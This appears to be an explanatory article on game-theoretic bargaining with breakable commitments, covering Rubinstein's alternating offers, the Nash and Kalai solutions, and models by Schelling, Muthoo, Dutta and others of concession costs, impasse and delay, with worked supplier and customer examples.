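# Bargaining over many rounds with commitments that can be broken: when threats of breach help or hurt efficient agreement

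## What is bargaining with breakable commitments?

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. Usually they all prefer any of a range of terms to no deal, but within that range, more for one party means less for another. Parties therefore try to limit their own options by making commitments. For example, a union leader might vow in public never to take less than a certain wage, or a firm might sign a contract with penalties for late delivery. Few such commitments are absolute, since the leader can still accept less and the firm can still deliver late if they bear the penalty. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the economics of contract both deal with how the size of that penalty affects who gets what, and whether the parties reach a deal at all.

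A supplier can make one batch of parts a month for one customer. The batch costs the supplier $60 to make and is worth $160 to the customer. At any price in between, both gain, and their gains add up to $100. This total gain from reaching an agreement is the surplus. The price only determines how they divide it. At $110 each side gets $50, while at $140 the supplier gets $80 and the customer $20. A month that ends without agreement is an impasse. What a party gets in that case is its disagreement payoff, here zero for both. If a second buyer were willing to pay $80, the supplier's disagreement payoff would rise to $20 and the surplus from dealing with the first customer would fall to $80.

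An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every price from $60 to $160 is efficient as long as the batch changes hands, so efficiency does not measure fairness. An impasse is inefficient, and so is delay, because money later is worth less than money now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one round later is worth today. With δ = 0.9 and a round of one month, $50 next month is worth $45 now, and two parties who settle the same deal a month late each lose a tenth of their gain. The discount factor can also be used to value the whole relationship. A gain of $50 every month, starting next month and continuing forever, is worth $50 × δ/(1 − δ) = $450 today.

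### Threats and equilibrium

Suppose the supplier threatens to make nothing this month unless the customer pays $150, and the customer replies with a final offer of $110. The supplier would gain $50 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it will accept. Its threat was not credible, because a credible threat is one that the threatening party would find it worthwhile to carry out if refused. If a second buyer offered $130, the supplier could credibly threaten to refuse $110, but not $135. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), from which most of this literature descends, likewise distinguishes threats that merely tell the other side what one would do anyway from threats of mutual harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict when the time came. Threats of the second kind need some further device to make them believable.

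Game theorists build this test into their main solution concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which each party's plan is its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. Suppose the supplier proposes a split of the $100, the customer accepts or refuses, and the game ends. The customer might plan to refuse anything under $50. If the supplier believed this, it would offer $50, and neither would have a reason to change course. But a customer offered $10 would be choosing between $10 and nothing, so refusing would not be the best choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the whole surplus to the proposer. They add that most people do not behave like this. Many experimental outcomes lie near an even split or two thirds to one third, which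 they attribute to a taste for fairness and to the responder's readiness to reject an insulting offer.

### Rubinstein's alternating-offers game

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus, one proposal per round, until one accepts the other's proposal. There is no limit on the number of rounds. Let x be the share that a proposer can keep, and suppose that both sides have the same discount factor δ. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer next round and can then keep x, which is worth δx today. The current proposer therefore has to offer only δx and keeps 1 − δx. This share is also x, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The responder gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer takes about $52.60 of the $100 and the responder about $47.40, which is what $52.60 a month later is worth today.

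If the two sides differ in patience, the proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 who faces a responder with 0.8 gets about 71% of the surplus; if the two numbers are swapped, the proposer gets about 36%. So patience can matter far more than making the first offer. The outcome also depends on the procedure. In the variants that Osborne and Rubinstein work through, whoever makes the last offer gets the whole surplus if the last round is known and there is no discounting. If only one side may make offers and both sides discount, the side making offers gets the whole surplus, however impatient it is.

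In the alternating-offers game, the parties agree in the first round. Each can work out what would follow a refusal, so the proposer offers just enough to be accepted. The threat of delay therefore affects the split even though no delay occurs. Parties can also agree without delay when bargaining is repeated. *Repeated bargaining* models a setting in which a new surplus arrives every period. A refused offer starts a dispute, and the parties lose every surplus that arrives before the dispute ends. The model has one equilibrium in which strategies do not depend on the date, and in it the parties agree in every period.

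There is a simpler benchmark with no offers and no clock. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which outcome two rational and equally skilled bargainers should expect, and his answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. No other available outcome may be better for both parties, a symmetrical situation must give them equal gains, and removing options they would not have picked must not change their choice. When money can change hands freely, the formula gives both sides the same monetary gain over disagreement. The supplier and the customer would settle on $110. If the supplier could instead sell to the second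 buyer for $80, the price would be $120, leaving the supplier and the customer each $40 better off than without a deal. Rubinstein's split approaches the same division as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99, the proposer gets 50.25% of the surplus.

Both benchmarks leave out broken commitments. In Rubinstein's game, an accepted offer ends the game and binds both players, so nobody can fail to deliver or pay. Nash restricted his problem to cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out breach of contract. Osborne and Rubinstein spell out a further assumption, that players care about the terms and date of the agreement but not about the path of offers that led to it. A supplier who has sworn to hold out for $140 does care about the path, because selling at $110 hurts more than it would have without the oath.

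In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides commit to a minimum share before each round. A commitment has a small cost, which rises with the share, and it lapses when the round ends. The parties still agree at once, but the advantage shifts from the proposer to the responder. As the cost of commitment falls towards zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the proposer's share approaches δ/(1 + δ) and the responder's approaches 1/(1 + δ). The proposer has no use for a commitment because it already chooses the offer. The responder commits to taking everything except the smallest share the proposer would accept rather than wait. Compared with bargaining without commitments, this moves only about $5 of the $100 to the responder at δ = 0.9, but a third of the surplus at δ = 0.5.

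### Demands and agreements

This literature uses "commitment" for two different things. One is a demand made before any agreement exists. A demand commitment is an announced minimum share that is costly or impossible to give up later, and the concession cost (some papers call it a revoking cost) is what a party loses by retreating from it. Say the supplier announces a price of $140 and the customer offers $110. If the concession cost is $30, the supplier still gains $20 by giving in, so it will. If the concession cost is $60, the supplier would lose $10 by giving in, so it prefers an impasse. A customer who knows this can either pay $140 and keep $20 or get nothing. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) describes such commitments as partial, because a party can revoke them but may incur a cost by doing so.

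The other is an agreement already reached. Suppose the two have signed at $110 and, before delivery, a stranger offers the supplier $150 for the batch. Selling to the stranger would bring in an extra $40, but it would be a breach, which is a failure to do what an existing agreement requires. The breach cost is everything the supplier would lose by breaching, including damages, any fixed penalty and lost future dealings. The supplier sells to the stranger if the breach cost is $30, but delivers the parts to the customer if it is $50.

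The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the customer wants the supplier to drop its demand commitment and keep its delivery promise. Schelling therefore treats a demand commitment as one made to a third party, real or fictitious, because it would be worthless if the adversary could cancel it. A promise is made to the adversary, or partner, who can cancel it at will. Parties need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat.

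A court is the obvious source of penalties for breaking an agreement. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to a firm, or risk being damaged by it, without some such recourse. A contractor with no assets to pay damages lacks that power and may lose the deal as a result. The law can also make demands harder to abandon. A government negotiator bound by a statute cannot give way on what it fixes while the legislature is out of session.

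The parties may also set a penalty themselves. A contract can state a sum owed for non-performance, and a bargainer can attach a penalty to a demand. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer a total of more than $21,000, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

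An audience can also punish a broken commitment, even without a written penalty. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks until the officials would lose their posts if they settled below the announced figure, and national representatives issue public statements that would make any concession look like appeasement. This works only if the audience can see both the opening demand and the final terms, so an agreement on secrecy greatly weakens the commitment. According to Schelling, neither side can be sure how strong such a commitment is, so one of them can easily overreach.

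Finally, the cost of breaking a commitment can be the loss of future dealings, with no outsider involved. Suppose the customer takes June's batch and refuses to pay the $110 for it. If the supplier would then never deal with the customer again, the customer would lose $50 a month, worth $450 today at δ = 0.9, so it does better to pay. Refusing to pay is worthwhile only if δ is below about 0.69. Future dealings can also support a demand, since a party may refuse to concede in June because the other side would then expect it to concede in July.

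### Renegotiation

Renegotiation means replacing an agreement's terms, or a planned punishment, by mutual consent. It differs from breach in that both parties want it, at least by the time it happens. If the cost of making the batch jumps to $120 after the two have signed at $110, the supplier loses $10 by delivering but only $5 by breaching, so it would rather default. A new price of $130 leaves both better off than a default would.

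Demand commitments can be undone in the same way. In the house example, the seller could find the outsider who holds the buyer's bet and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from it. The outsider has reason to accept, because a sale at $16,000 would bring the outsider nothing. Schelling observes that most contractual commitments of this sort only move the negotiation to someone else, who the committed party hopes will be hard to find or persuade.

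The parties can also agree to cancel a punishment. If the supplier carries out its threat to stop dealing with a customer who cheats, it loses $50 a month too. The threat may still be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since neither party gains by returning alone to a relationship that the other has given up. But both would gain by agreeing to resume trade, and a customer who foresees this has much less to fear. Farrell and Maskin (1989) made this objection precise in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. In plain terms, an equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly want to replace any of its plans, including its punishments. This requirement makes some threats useless, but it can also prevent wasteful delay. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, uses it to represent bargainers who are familiar with each other and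 finds that they agree immediately, whereas other equilibria of the same model involve delay.

### The puzzle

Stronger commitments can help or hurt bargaining. A supplier with a reputation to lose can promise delivery in June, and the customer can plan around it. The same reputation makes the supplier credible when it announces a price of $140. Suppose the order costs the supplier $60 and is worth $160 to the customer, who has an equally valuable reputation and has announced a limit of $80. Each side has then claimed $80 of a $100 surplus, and they cannot agree unless one backs down and damages its reputation. Weaker commitments would make these demands less credible, but they would also make the promise to deliver less credible, and a customer who cannot rely on delivery may not sign at any price.

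How far promises can be made firmer without also making demands firmer depends on the source of the penalty for breaking a commitment. Damages for breach of contract apply to a signed agreement and not to the bargaining before it, so in principle a court can strengthen promises alone. With a reputation for never backing down, the two effects are harder to separate, and in a long relationship the parties may have little else to hold them to their commitments.

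## When does a demand that is costly to retract win a better share, and when does it cause deadlock?

A party that has ensured it would lose something by backing down can often get more than one that is free to give way. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he had this idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The resulting 1956 essay became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

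Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, the first firm offer ends the bargaining. The buyer of the $20,000 house could swear to pay no more than $16,000, without needing a bet with an outsider. If the seller had first sworn to take no less than $19,000, the buyer would have paid that.

Now suppose that the two bargain by letter, and that an oath binds from the moment of signing. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller has already mailed an oath to accept no less than $19,000. No price satisfies both oaths, so the sale falls through although both wanted it. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage here, because the other cannot send a message to deter it from committing and can avoid deadlock only by not committing. Deadlock is also avoided if only one side belongs to the culture, because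 the other side can only haggle.

Commitment power is often just as uneven in real negotiations. A union that deals with many plants can argue that a concession at one would weaken its position at all the others, while a firm with a single plant and a single union has no such reputation to stake. If both sides are committed, they may still be able to agree. Schelling observes that a bare number makes a poor commitment, because it is hard to justify $2.07½ an hour over $2.02¼, so negotiators tie their demands to a principle such as profit sharing or the cost of living. An opponent who wants a concession can then suggest an interpretation of the principle that permits it, which makes the concession less damaging to make.

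Schelling's argument allows for both better terms and stalemate, but it does not predict when each will occur. Later theorists turned it into games with two stages. In the first stage, both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, the parties have a deal. If not, the second stage determines whether anyone backs down. The models differ mainly in this second stage, which is why some predict efficient agreement and others frequent impasse.

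### Concession costs that both sides know

Abhinay Muthoo studied demands that a party can revoke at a known cost. *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining* (Muthoo 1992) combines Nash's simultaneous demands with Rubinstein's alternating offers to explore how the cost of revoking a demand affects what the parties demand. The model in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996) has only one round, and each party's concession cost rises with the amount it concedes. If the demands clash, the parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, calculated from their payoffs after concession costs. Under certain assumptions about the cost functions, Muthoo proves that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that a party's share rises with its own marginal concession cost, which is the added cost of conceding one more unit.

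A linear example shows where the advantage comes from. Let party 1 lose k₁ dollars for every dollar by which it falls short of its demand, and let party 2 lose k₂. Suppose the two demands slightly exceed the surplus. Moving one dollar from party 2 to party 1 then gains party 1 1 + k₁ dollars, the dollar itself plus k₁ in saved concession costs, while party 2 loses 1 + k₂. The Nash formula divides each amount by that party's share, z₁ or z₂, and sets the results equal, so (1 + k₁)/z₁ = (1 + k₂)/z₂. Party 1's share is therefore (1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂). With k₁ = 20 and k₂ = 10, party 1 gets about 66% of the surplus.

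This model assumes that parties with clashing demands will find a compromise. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) drops that assumption. After a clash, each party must either stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, without knowing what the other will do. If both stick, they reach an impasse and get nothing. If only one accepts, it gets what the other offered, minus its own concession cost. If both accept, they settle halfway between their demands, and each bears the cost of getting less than it demanded.

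Suppose the supplier and customer have a surplus of $100 to divide, and each loses $1 for every dollar it concedes. They expect to settle at a price of $140, which gives the supplier $80 and the customer $20. The customer could instead announce that it will pay no more than $110, which would give it $50. If it later paid $140, it would gain $20 from the trade but lose $30 by retreating, so it would rather have no deal. If the supplier accepted $110, it would gain $50 and lose $30 by retreating, which leaves it $20 ahead. The supplier therefore gives in. Its high demand left the customer too little to make retreating worthwhile.

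The same reasoning gives the limits on what either side can get. Start from demands that exactly use up the surplus, so that z₁ + z₂ = 1, and let party 2 raise its demand by ε. If party 2 then had to back down, it would get z₂ − k₂ε, so it prefers an impasse whenever ε > z₂/k₂. Party 1 would get z₁ − (1 + k₁)ε by backing down, so it is willing to do so as long as ε < z₁/(1 + k₁). If some ε meets both conditions, party 2 can force a concession, and the original split cannot be an equilibrium. For the split to be stable, therefore, z₁/(1 + k₁) must not exceed z₂/k₂. Party 1 could try the same thing, which gives a second condition with the roles exchanged. Together they require that

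k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) ≤ z₁ ≤ (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂)

Every split in this range is an equilibrium. More than one split can be an equilibrium because, after a small increase in one demand, each party may be willing to back down if it expects the other to stick to its demand. In the equilibria that Dutta constructs, the party that raised its demand backs down, so it gains nothing from the increase.

| k₁ | k₂ | Party 1's share in Dutta's game | Party 1's share in Muthoo's game |
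|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% to 66.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 47.6% to 52.4% | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 64.5% to 67.7% | 65.6% |
| 200 | 100 | 66.4% to 66.8% | 66.6% |

In both games, party 1 gains when its own concession cost rises and loses when party 2's rises. If both costs rise together, neither party gains much. If a union and an employer both work up their supporters before wage talks, they may end up with about the same deal as if neither had. Dutta proves that the same pattern holds when concession costs and payoffs are not linear. Raising one party's cost function increases both the lowest and the highest share that party can get in equilibrium, and narrows the gap between them.

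These outcomes are also efficient. If the demands exceed the surplus and one party backs down, that party could have asked for the smaller share from the start and avoided the concession cost. If neither backs down, either could have asked for what the other left over and got something instead of nothing. So clashing demands cannot be an equilibrium, at least if neither party chooses its demand at random, which is the case Dutta analyses. In equilibrium the parties never incur the concession costs, but the costs still determine which demands are safe to make.

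Very high concession costs bring the game close to a simpler one that Nash described in 1953, in which two parties each name a share and get it if the shares add up to no more than the surplus. Otherwise both get nothing. Every division that uses up the whole surplus is an equilibrium of Nash's game, since asking for more destroys the deal and asking for less leaves money unclaimed. But when concession costs are high and still finite, only a narrow range of divisions can be equilibria, and this range shrinks to a single division as the costs grow without limit. In Dutta's game, the ratio of the parties' payoffs at that division equals the ratio of their marginal concession costs. A party whose costs are always twice the other's gets two thirds of the surplus if both value money linearly.

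Higher costs narrow the range of possible agreements, but they also allow smaller misjudgements to cause an impasse. In equilibrium, each party correctly anticipates the other's demand, which is hard to do when many splits are possible. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the supplier and customer could each mistakenly claim $66 of the $100, and either could still afford to back down. With k₁ = k₂ = 10, they would be stuck if each claimed $53, because accepting $47 would mean paying $60 in concession costs.

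### Concession costs that come to light after the demands

A party often cannot tell in advance how much it would lose by backing down from a demand. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the first formal model of Schelling's argument, assumes that each party learns its own loss only after making its demand, and decides whether to back down without seeing the other's. Crawford could not solve the game for losses drawn from a continuous range, so his results are for losses that are either zero or so large that a party would never back down.

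*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies the model. Each party's cost turns out to be high with probability q and otherwise zero, independently of the other's. If q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse. To see why, suppose q = 0.4 and the supplier and customer are about to split the $100 evenly. The supplier considers asking for $75 instead, while the customer still asks for $50. A party with zero cost then backs down, and a party with a high cost sticks to its demand.

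| Concession costs | Probability | Supplier gets | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for both | 16% | $0 | $0 |
| High for the supplier only | 24% | $75 | $25 |
| High for the customer only | 24% | $50 | $50 |
| Zero for both | 36% | $62.50 | $37.50 |
| Expected payoff | | $52.50 | $31.50 |

The supplier gains $2.50 on average, so the even split is not stable. The customer loses $18.50, and together they lose $16 because they waste the whole surplus 16% of the time. If q were 0.6, the same increase would give the supplier only $40 on average, and it would do better to ask for $50. The supplier is therefore more tempted to raise its demand when commitments are unreliable, because both sides are then less likely to be unable to retreat.

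Impasse is still possible when q is high. Dutta shows that for any q between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which each party demands (1 + q)/2 of the surplus and they fail to agree with probability q². At q = 0.9, each demands $95 of the $100, they reach an impasse 81% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of $9.50. Neither would do better by giving in at the start, because the other's demand leaves only $5. An even split is also an equilibrium at q = 0.9, so whether the parties lose most of the surplus or none of it depends on what they expect of each other.

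The hidden information is not essential. Dutta also considers the case where both sides learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. If the costs are still either zero or prohibitive, it is an equilibrium at any q for both parties to demand everything, even if they are certain to face the same cost. When that shared cost is zero, the same party always backs down, whatever the two demanded. That party cannot change this by asking for less, so it has no reason to moderate its demand.

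### Demands that nobody can withdraw

Impasse can occur without uncertainty about costs. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) let both parties make irrevocable commitments at a low but positive cost. Both know the size of the surplus and that the other is rational. In the only equilibrium in which the two behave alike, they are very likely to disagree.

In a simple version of the game, two parties bargain over a surplus of 1. Each either commits to demanding all of it, at a cost c, or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the surplus equally. If only one commits, it gets the whole surplus, and if both commit, neither gets any. A party that commits incurs c whether or not the commitment works.

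Suppose that the other party commits with probability p. Committing then brings an expected 1 − p − c, because it pays off only if the other party stays flexible. Staying flexible brings (1 − p)/2. A party will randomise between the two only if they are equally good:

1 − p − c = (1 − p)/2, so p = 1 − 2c

At c = 0.05, each party commits with probability 0.9. Both commit, and so collide, 81% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.05, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed flexible. For any c below 0.5, the expected payoff equals c, so a lower commitment cost leaves both parties worse off. At c = 0.25, each commits half the time, they collide 25% of the time, and each expects 0.25. As c approaches zero, collision becomes almost certain and the expected gains from a deal disappear.

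A more modest demand does not solve the problem. If both parties commit to exactly half, either could save c by staying flexible and accepting the half the other left. But once one party is flexible, the other would rather commit to everything. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites earlier work by Renou and by Bade and colleagues showing that commitments that are free, permanent and certain to succeed do not remove any equilibrium of the underlying game. So at c = 0, both parties asking for half is again an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because a flexible party does just as well if the other asks for half and better if the other asks for slightly more.

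The parties avoid an impasse in equilibria where only one of them commits. The committed party gets 1 − c and the flexible party gets nothing. The flexible party has no reason to commit too, because this would only cause an impasse and cost it c. The parties waste no more than c, but they need some way of knowing who is to commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that a strongly unequal authority relationship is the only alternative to costly conflict. In their model, the parties cannot reach efficient compromises even with unlimited side payments.

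Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 article adds the possibility that a commitment attempt fails. Suppose that an attempt to claim all of the $100 costs $2 and succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the other party's attempt. A party whose attempt fails is in the same position as one that stayed flexible. If the other party stays flexible, attempting to commit brings an expected $93, compared with $50 for staying flexible. If the other party attempts to commit, making an attempt brings an expected $7.50, compared with $5 for staying flexible. So each party should make the attempt whatever the other does. Each then expects $7.50, and 81% of the time both attempts succeed and the parties reach an impasse. The lopsided equilibria disappear because the party that would have given way now gains by making its own attempt, in case the other's fails.

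### Backing down as a choice

This result depends on a random device that determines whether a party sticks to its demand. In the conference version of *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) accepts that circumstances may force a party to stick, for example because retreating would cost too much. It is less clear why anything would force a party to back down whatever the other side does. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, the device can make two parties that have each demanded everything retreat at the same time. If they could choose, each would prefer to hold out when the other was about to retreat.

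Dutta's alternative keeps the uncertainty but lets each party choose whether to back down. The parties make their demands before they know the costs of conceding, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of those costs before choosing. The costs can take any value from zero to more than the whole surplus, and do not depend on the size of the concession. Dutta proves that if both parties face the same cost and the errors in their readings are small enough, they never reach an impasse in equilibrium. This holds for any continuous distribution of the cost over that range, provided that the parties do not randomise their demands.

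Suppose the supplier claims $80 and the customer $60. By backing down, the supplier would get $40 minus the cost, and the customer $20 minus the cost. If the cost is above $40, either would lose money by backing down. Between $20 and $40, only the customer would. Below $20, either could back down without losing money, and with exact information each might expect the other to do it. Small errors in reading the cost remove this ambiguity. A supplier that reads the cost as just under $20 must allow for the chance that the customer has read it as just over $20 and will certainly hold out, so backing down is safer for the supplier. The customer can foresee this and hold out at slightly lower readings too, so the supplier also backs down at those. The same reasoning then applies at successively lower costs, down to zero.

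So if either party backs down, the one with the higher demand does. That party would have done better to ask at the start for what the other side left over. Equal but excessive demands are also unstable, because either party could ask for slightly less and make the other back down. Each party wants to undercut the other while their demands clash, so clashing demands cannot be an equilibrium.

The conclusion is weaker if the two parties face different, independent costs. Dutta shows that an even split is an equilibrium, and impasse is not, if both costs lean towards the high end, meaning that each cost distribution first-order stochastically dominates the uniform distribution. Each cost is then at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be if all values were equally likely. Similarly, Crawford finds that agreement is easier to reconcile with a commitment that is likely to hold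 than with one that will probably fail. If the costs lean towards the low end, Dutta's result does not rule out impasse.

Dutta's main example is a dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their incompatible demands, neither could be sure whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed strong support for Hazare, who would have lost credibility with his many followers if he had retreated. The government had less to lose, and it backed down. Dutta argues that the costs of backing down often become visible to everyone before either side has to decide whether to concede. A negotiator who answers to a private board or a small faction may be closer to Crawford's model, because the other side cannot see how much that negotiator would lose by conceding.

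The agreement result is sensitive to details that would be hard to observe in a real dispute. In one of Dutta's examples, the parties share a cost drawn from a continuous range and learn it exactly, and impasse is possible again. Impasse is also possible when a shared cost must be either zero or prohibitive, but Dutta's theorem rules it out if intermediate costs have even a tiny probability and the parties' readings of the cost are slightly inaccurate. Uncertainty about commitment therefore does not have to cause impasse, but the theorem is weak evidence that any particular pair of negotiators will agree.

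According to Chlaß and Miettinen, bargaining is efficient when backing down is a deliberate choice and both parties know what it costs. Commitments then typically affect only who gets what. Muthoo's 1996 model and Dutta's model with known costs make both assumptions. Crawford's model drops the assumption of known costs, while in Ellingsen and Miettinen's a retreat is either impossible or a matter of chance. Dutta's work on uncertain costs shows that bargaining is still efficient if the parties learn the costs after making their demands, as long as the party that asks for more is the one that has to back down.

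## What changes when bargaining continues over many rounds?

In the one-round models, parties whose demands clash either back down or get nothing. Most negotiators can meet again, so an impasse delays agreement but does not destroy the whole surplus. Both sides therefore lose less by holding out, and it is not obvious whether this makes agreement more or less likely. The effect depends largely on what they are dividing in later rounds. The supplier and customer may keep returning to the same unsettled $100, which loses value with every month of delay. Or they may have a new $100 to divide every month, in which case an impasse in June destroys June's surplus, and the terms they reach in June can affect what each of them expects in July.

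### Repeated attempts to divide one surplus

Dutta extends the one-round game with known concession costs to an unlimited number of rounds. Each round follows the rules of that game, and the linear version again has costs of k₁ and k₂ dollars per dollar conceded. But if the demands clash and both parties stick to them, they make new demands in the next round, and whatever they eventually get is discounted by the factor δ.

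Suppose the supplier and customer expect to settle at $140, which gives the supplier $80 and the customer $20. If this round fails, they will settle at the same price a month later. Let k₁ = k₂ = 1 and δ = 0.9. The customer now announces that it will pay no more than $137. If it then gave in and paid $140, it would get $20 from the trade minus $3 for conceding, or $17. Waiting a month is worth $18, so it keeps its commitment. The supplier would get $77 − $3 = $74 by accepting $137 and only $72 by waiting, so it accepts, and the $140 price is not stable.

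In the one-round game, the customer had to raise its demand by more than $20 before it would hold firm rather than retreat. When bargaining continues, an increase of more than $2 is enough, because the customer can fall back on next month's deal. The supplier has the same fallback, so it will not concede to an increase of $4 or more, whereas in one round it would have conceded to anything under $40. Both limits shrink to a tenth because a month's delay costs each side a tenth of its share. Because they shrink in proportion, the chance to try again does not change which splits are stable, as long as the parties are equally patient.

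Differences in patience do change the result. If z₁ and z₂ are the two shares, the stable splits are those for which

(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + k₂)/k₁

With k₁ = k₂ = 10 and equal patience, party 1 gets between 47.6% and 52.4%, the same range as in one round. If party 1's discount factor is 0.9 and party 2's is 0.8, party 1 gets between 64.5% and 68.8%. A patient party loses less by waiting, so it can stick to its demand when an impatient one would have to concede. A higher concession cost helps in the same way, as it did in one round.

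Dutta proves that these are exactly the splits that renegotiation-proof equilibria can produce. Such equilibria have no delay because the game after a failed round is identical to the game before it. If the parties would agree on an even split in month six, both would be better off agreeing on it in month one, so they would jointly want to replace any plan that makes them wait. Strangers, unlike parties who know each other well, may follow a custom of starting far apart even when both would gain by skipping it.

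### How long delay can last

Dutta's other equilibria can involve delay, at least if the parties fail to coordinate on a better equilibrium. As in the one-round game, no party ever concedes in equilibrium, so every round ends either with demands that exactly use up the surplus or with both parties sticking to incompatible demands. This holds for all equilibria in which the parties do not randomise their demands. The parties may fail to agree for several rounds, but they eventually divide the whole surplus.

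Delay can sustain itself when both sides expect it. Suppose the supplier and customer each claim all $100 now and expect to split it evenly in five months. Neither can end the dispute by giving in, because the other is offering nothing, and waiting is worth $29.50 to each. Either could still try a demand small enough that the other would rather accept it than wait, and this becomes easier as the expected delay grows.

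If k₁ = k₂ = 10 and agreement is delayed by 20 months, each party's eventual $50 is worth about $6 today. The supplier could instead drop its demand from $100 to $8. By conceding, the customer would get $92 and pay $80 in concession costs, leaving it $12. The supplier would get $8 at once. Both would do better than by waiting, so a 20-month delay is too long to be part of an equilibrium. If strategies may depend on the date but not on past demands, the longest possible delay before an even split is 17 months, by which time the surplus has lost five sixths of its value. Dutta also proves a limit on delay for strategies that do respond to past demands, provided that concession costs are not too small (k must be above about 1.6 when the costs are equal).

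The limit rises with the concession cost. At δ = 0.9, it is 3 months when both sides' costs are 1 and 37 months when both are 100, because a higher concession cost makes it harder to tempt the other side into conceding. Higher concession costs narrow the range of splits that well-acquainted parties might agree on, but they also allow strangers to waste more time before agreeing.

Demands may soften during such a delay. When agreement is far off, waiting is worth little, so each party must claim a lot to keep the other from settling early. For k₁ = k₂ = 10, δ = 0.9 and an eventual even split, Dutta's formula gives these minimum demands:

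| Months until agreement | Smallest demand each party can make |
|---|---|
| 17 | $100 |
| 10 | $89 |
| 5 | $75 |
| 1 | $56 |

In the row for five months, the customer gets $29.50 by waiting. If the supplier claimed less than $70.50, the customer would take the rest, which would be more than $29.50. If the supplier claimed $72, the customer could demand $30, and the supplier would concede because the gap between the two demands was so small. The supplier has to claim about $75 before neither move gets the customer more than waiting. These figures are minimums, and both parties could also demand everything until the last month, so the model allows demands to soften gradually but doesn't require it.

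The model assumes that a party can ask for less in a new round without penalty. Only accepting the other side's offer while one's own demand still stands counts as a concession. Dutta defends this assumption with an account of the talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty in an early round and had little room for compromise. In a later round, its negotiators no longer faced the same constraint and in effect backed down by sidestepping the question of sovereignty. Other theorists assume instead that a party commits once, at the start, and is penalized whenever its final share falls short of that first demand. Their assumption fits better when the party's audience has a long memory.

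### The split at very high concession costs

As both concession costs rise in a fixed ratio, the range of renegotiation-proof splits narrows to a single point. Let γ be the ratio of party 1's marginal concession cost to party 2's, for very small concessions. At the limit, the parties divide the whole surplus so that their payoffs satisfy

u₁/u₂ = γ × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁)

If the parties are equally patient and party 1's concession costs are twice party 2's, party 1 gets two thirds of a sum of money, as in the one-round game. If, in addition, party 1's discount factor is 0.95 and party 2's is 0.9, they split the money four to one, and party 1 gets 80%.

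This is an instance of the Kalai proportional solution, which Ehud Kalai introduced in 1977. The solution fixes a ratio between the two parties' gains over disagreement and picks the efficient outcome with that ratio. Its defining property is monotonicity, meaning that neither party loses when more outcomes become possible. Kalai left the ratio open, but Dutta's model derives it from the parties' patience and concession costs.

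An example Dutta takes from Kalai shows how the result differs from the Nash solution. Two equally patient parties with equal concession costs divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth $1 to either party, they take 50 each. If party 1 can instead cash its chips for $3 each, the Kalai solution with equal proportions gives it 25 chips and party 2 the other 75, so both end up with $75. The Nash solution still gives each party 50 chips, which are worth $150 to party 1 and $50 to party 2.

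Dutta gets the Kalai solution because, in this model, the penalty for conceding depends on how many chips a party gives up, not on how much the party values them. This assumption is plausible for an elected negotiator whose voters judge a concession by the number of chips given up, but less so for a firm that suffers more from conceding when more money is at stake.

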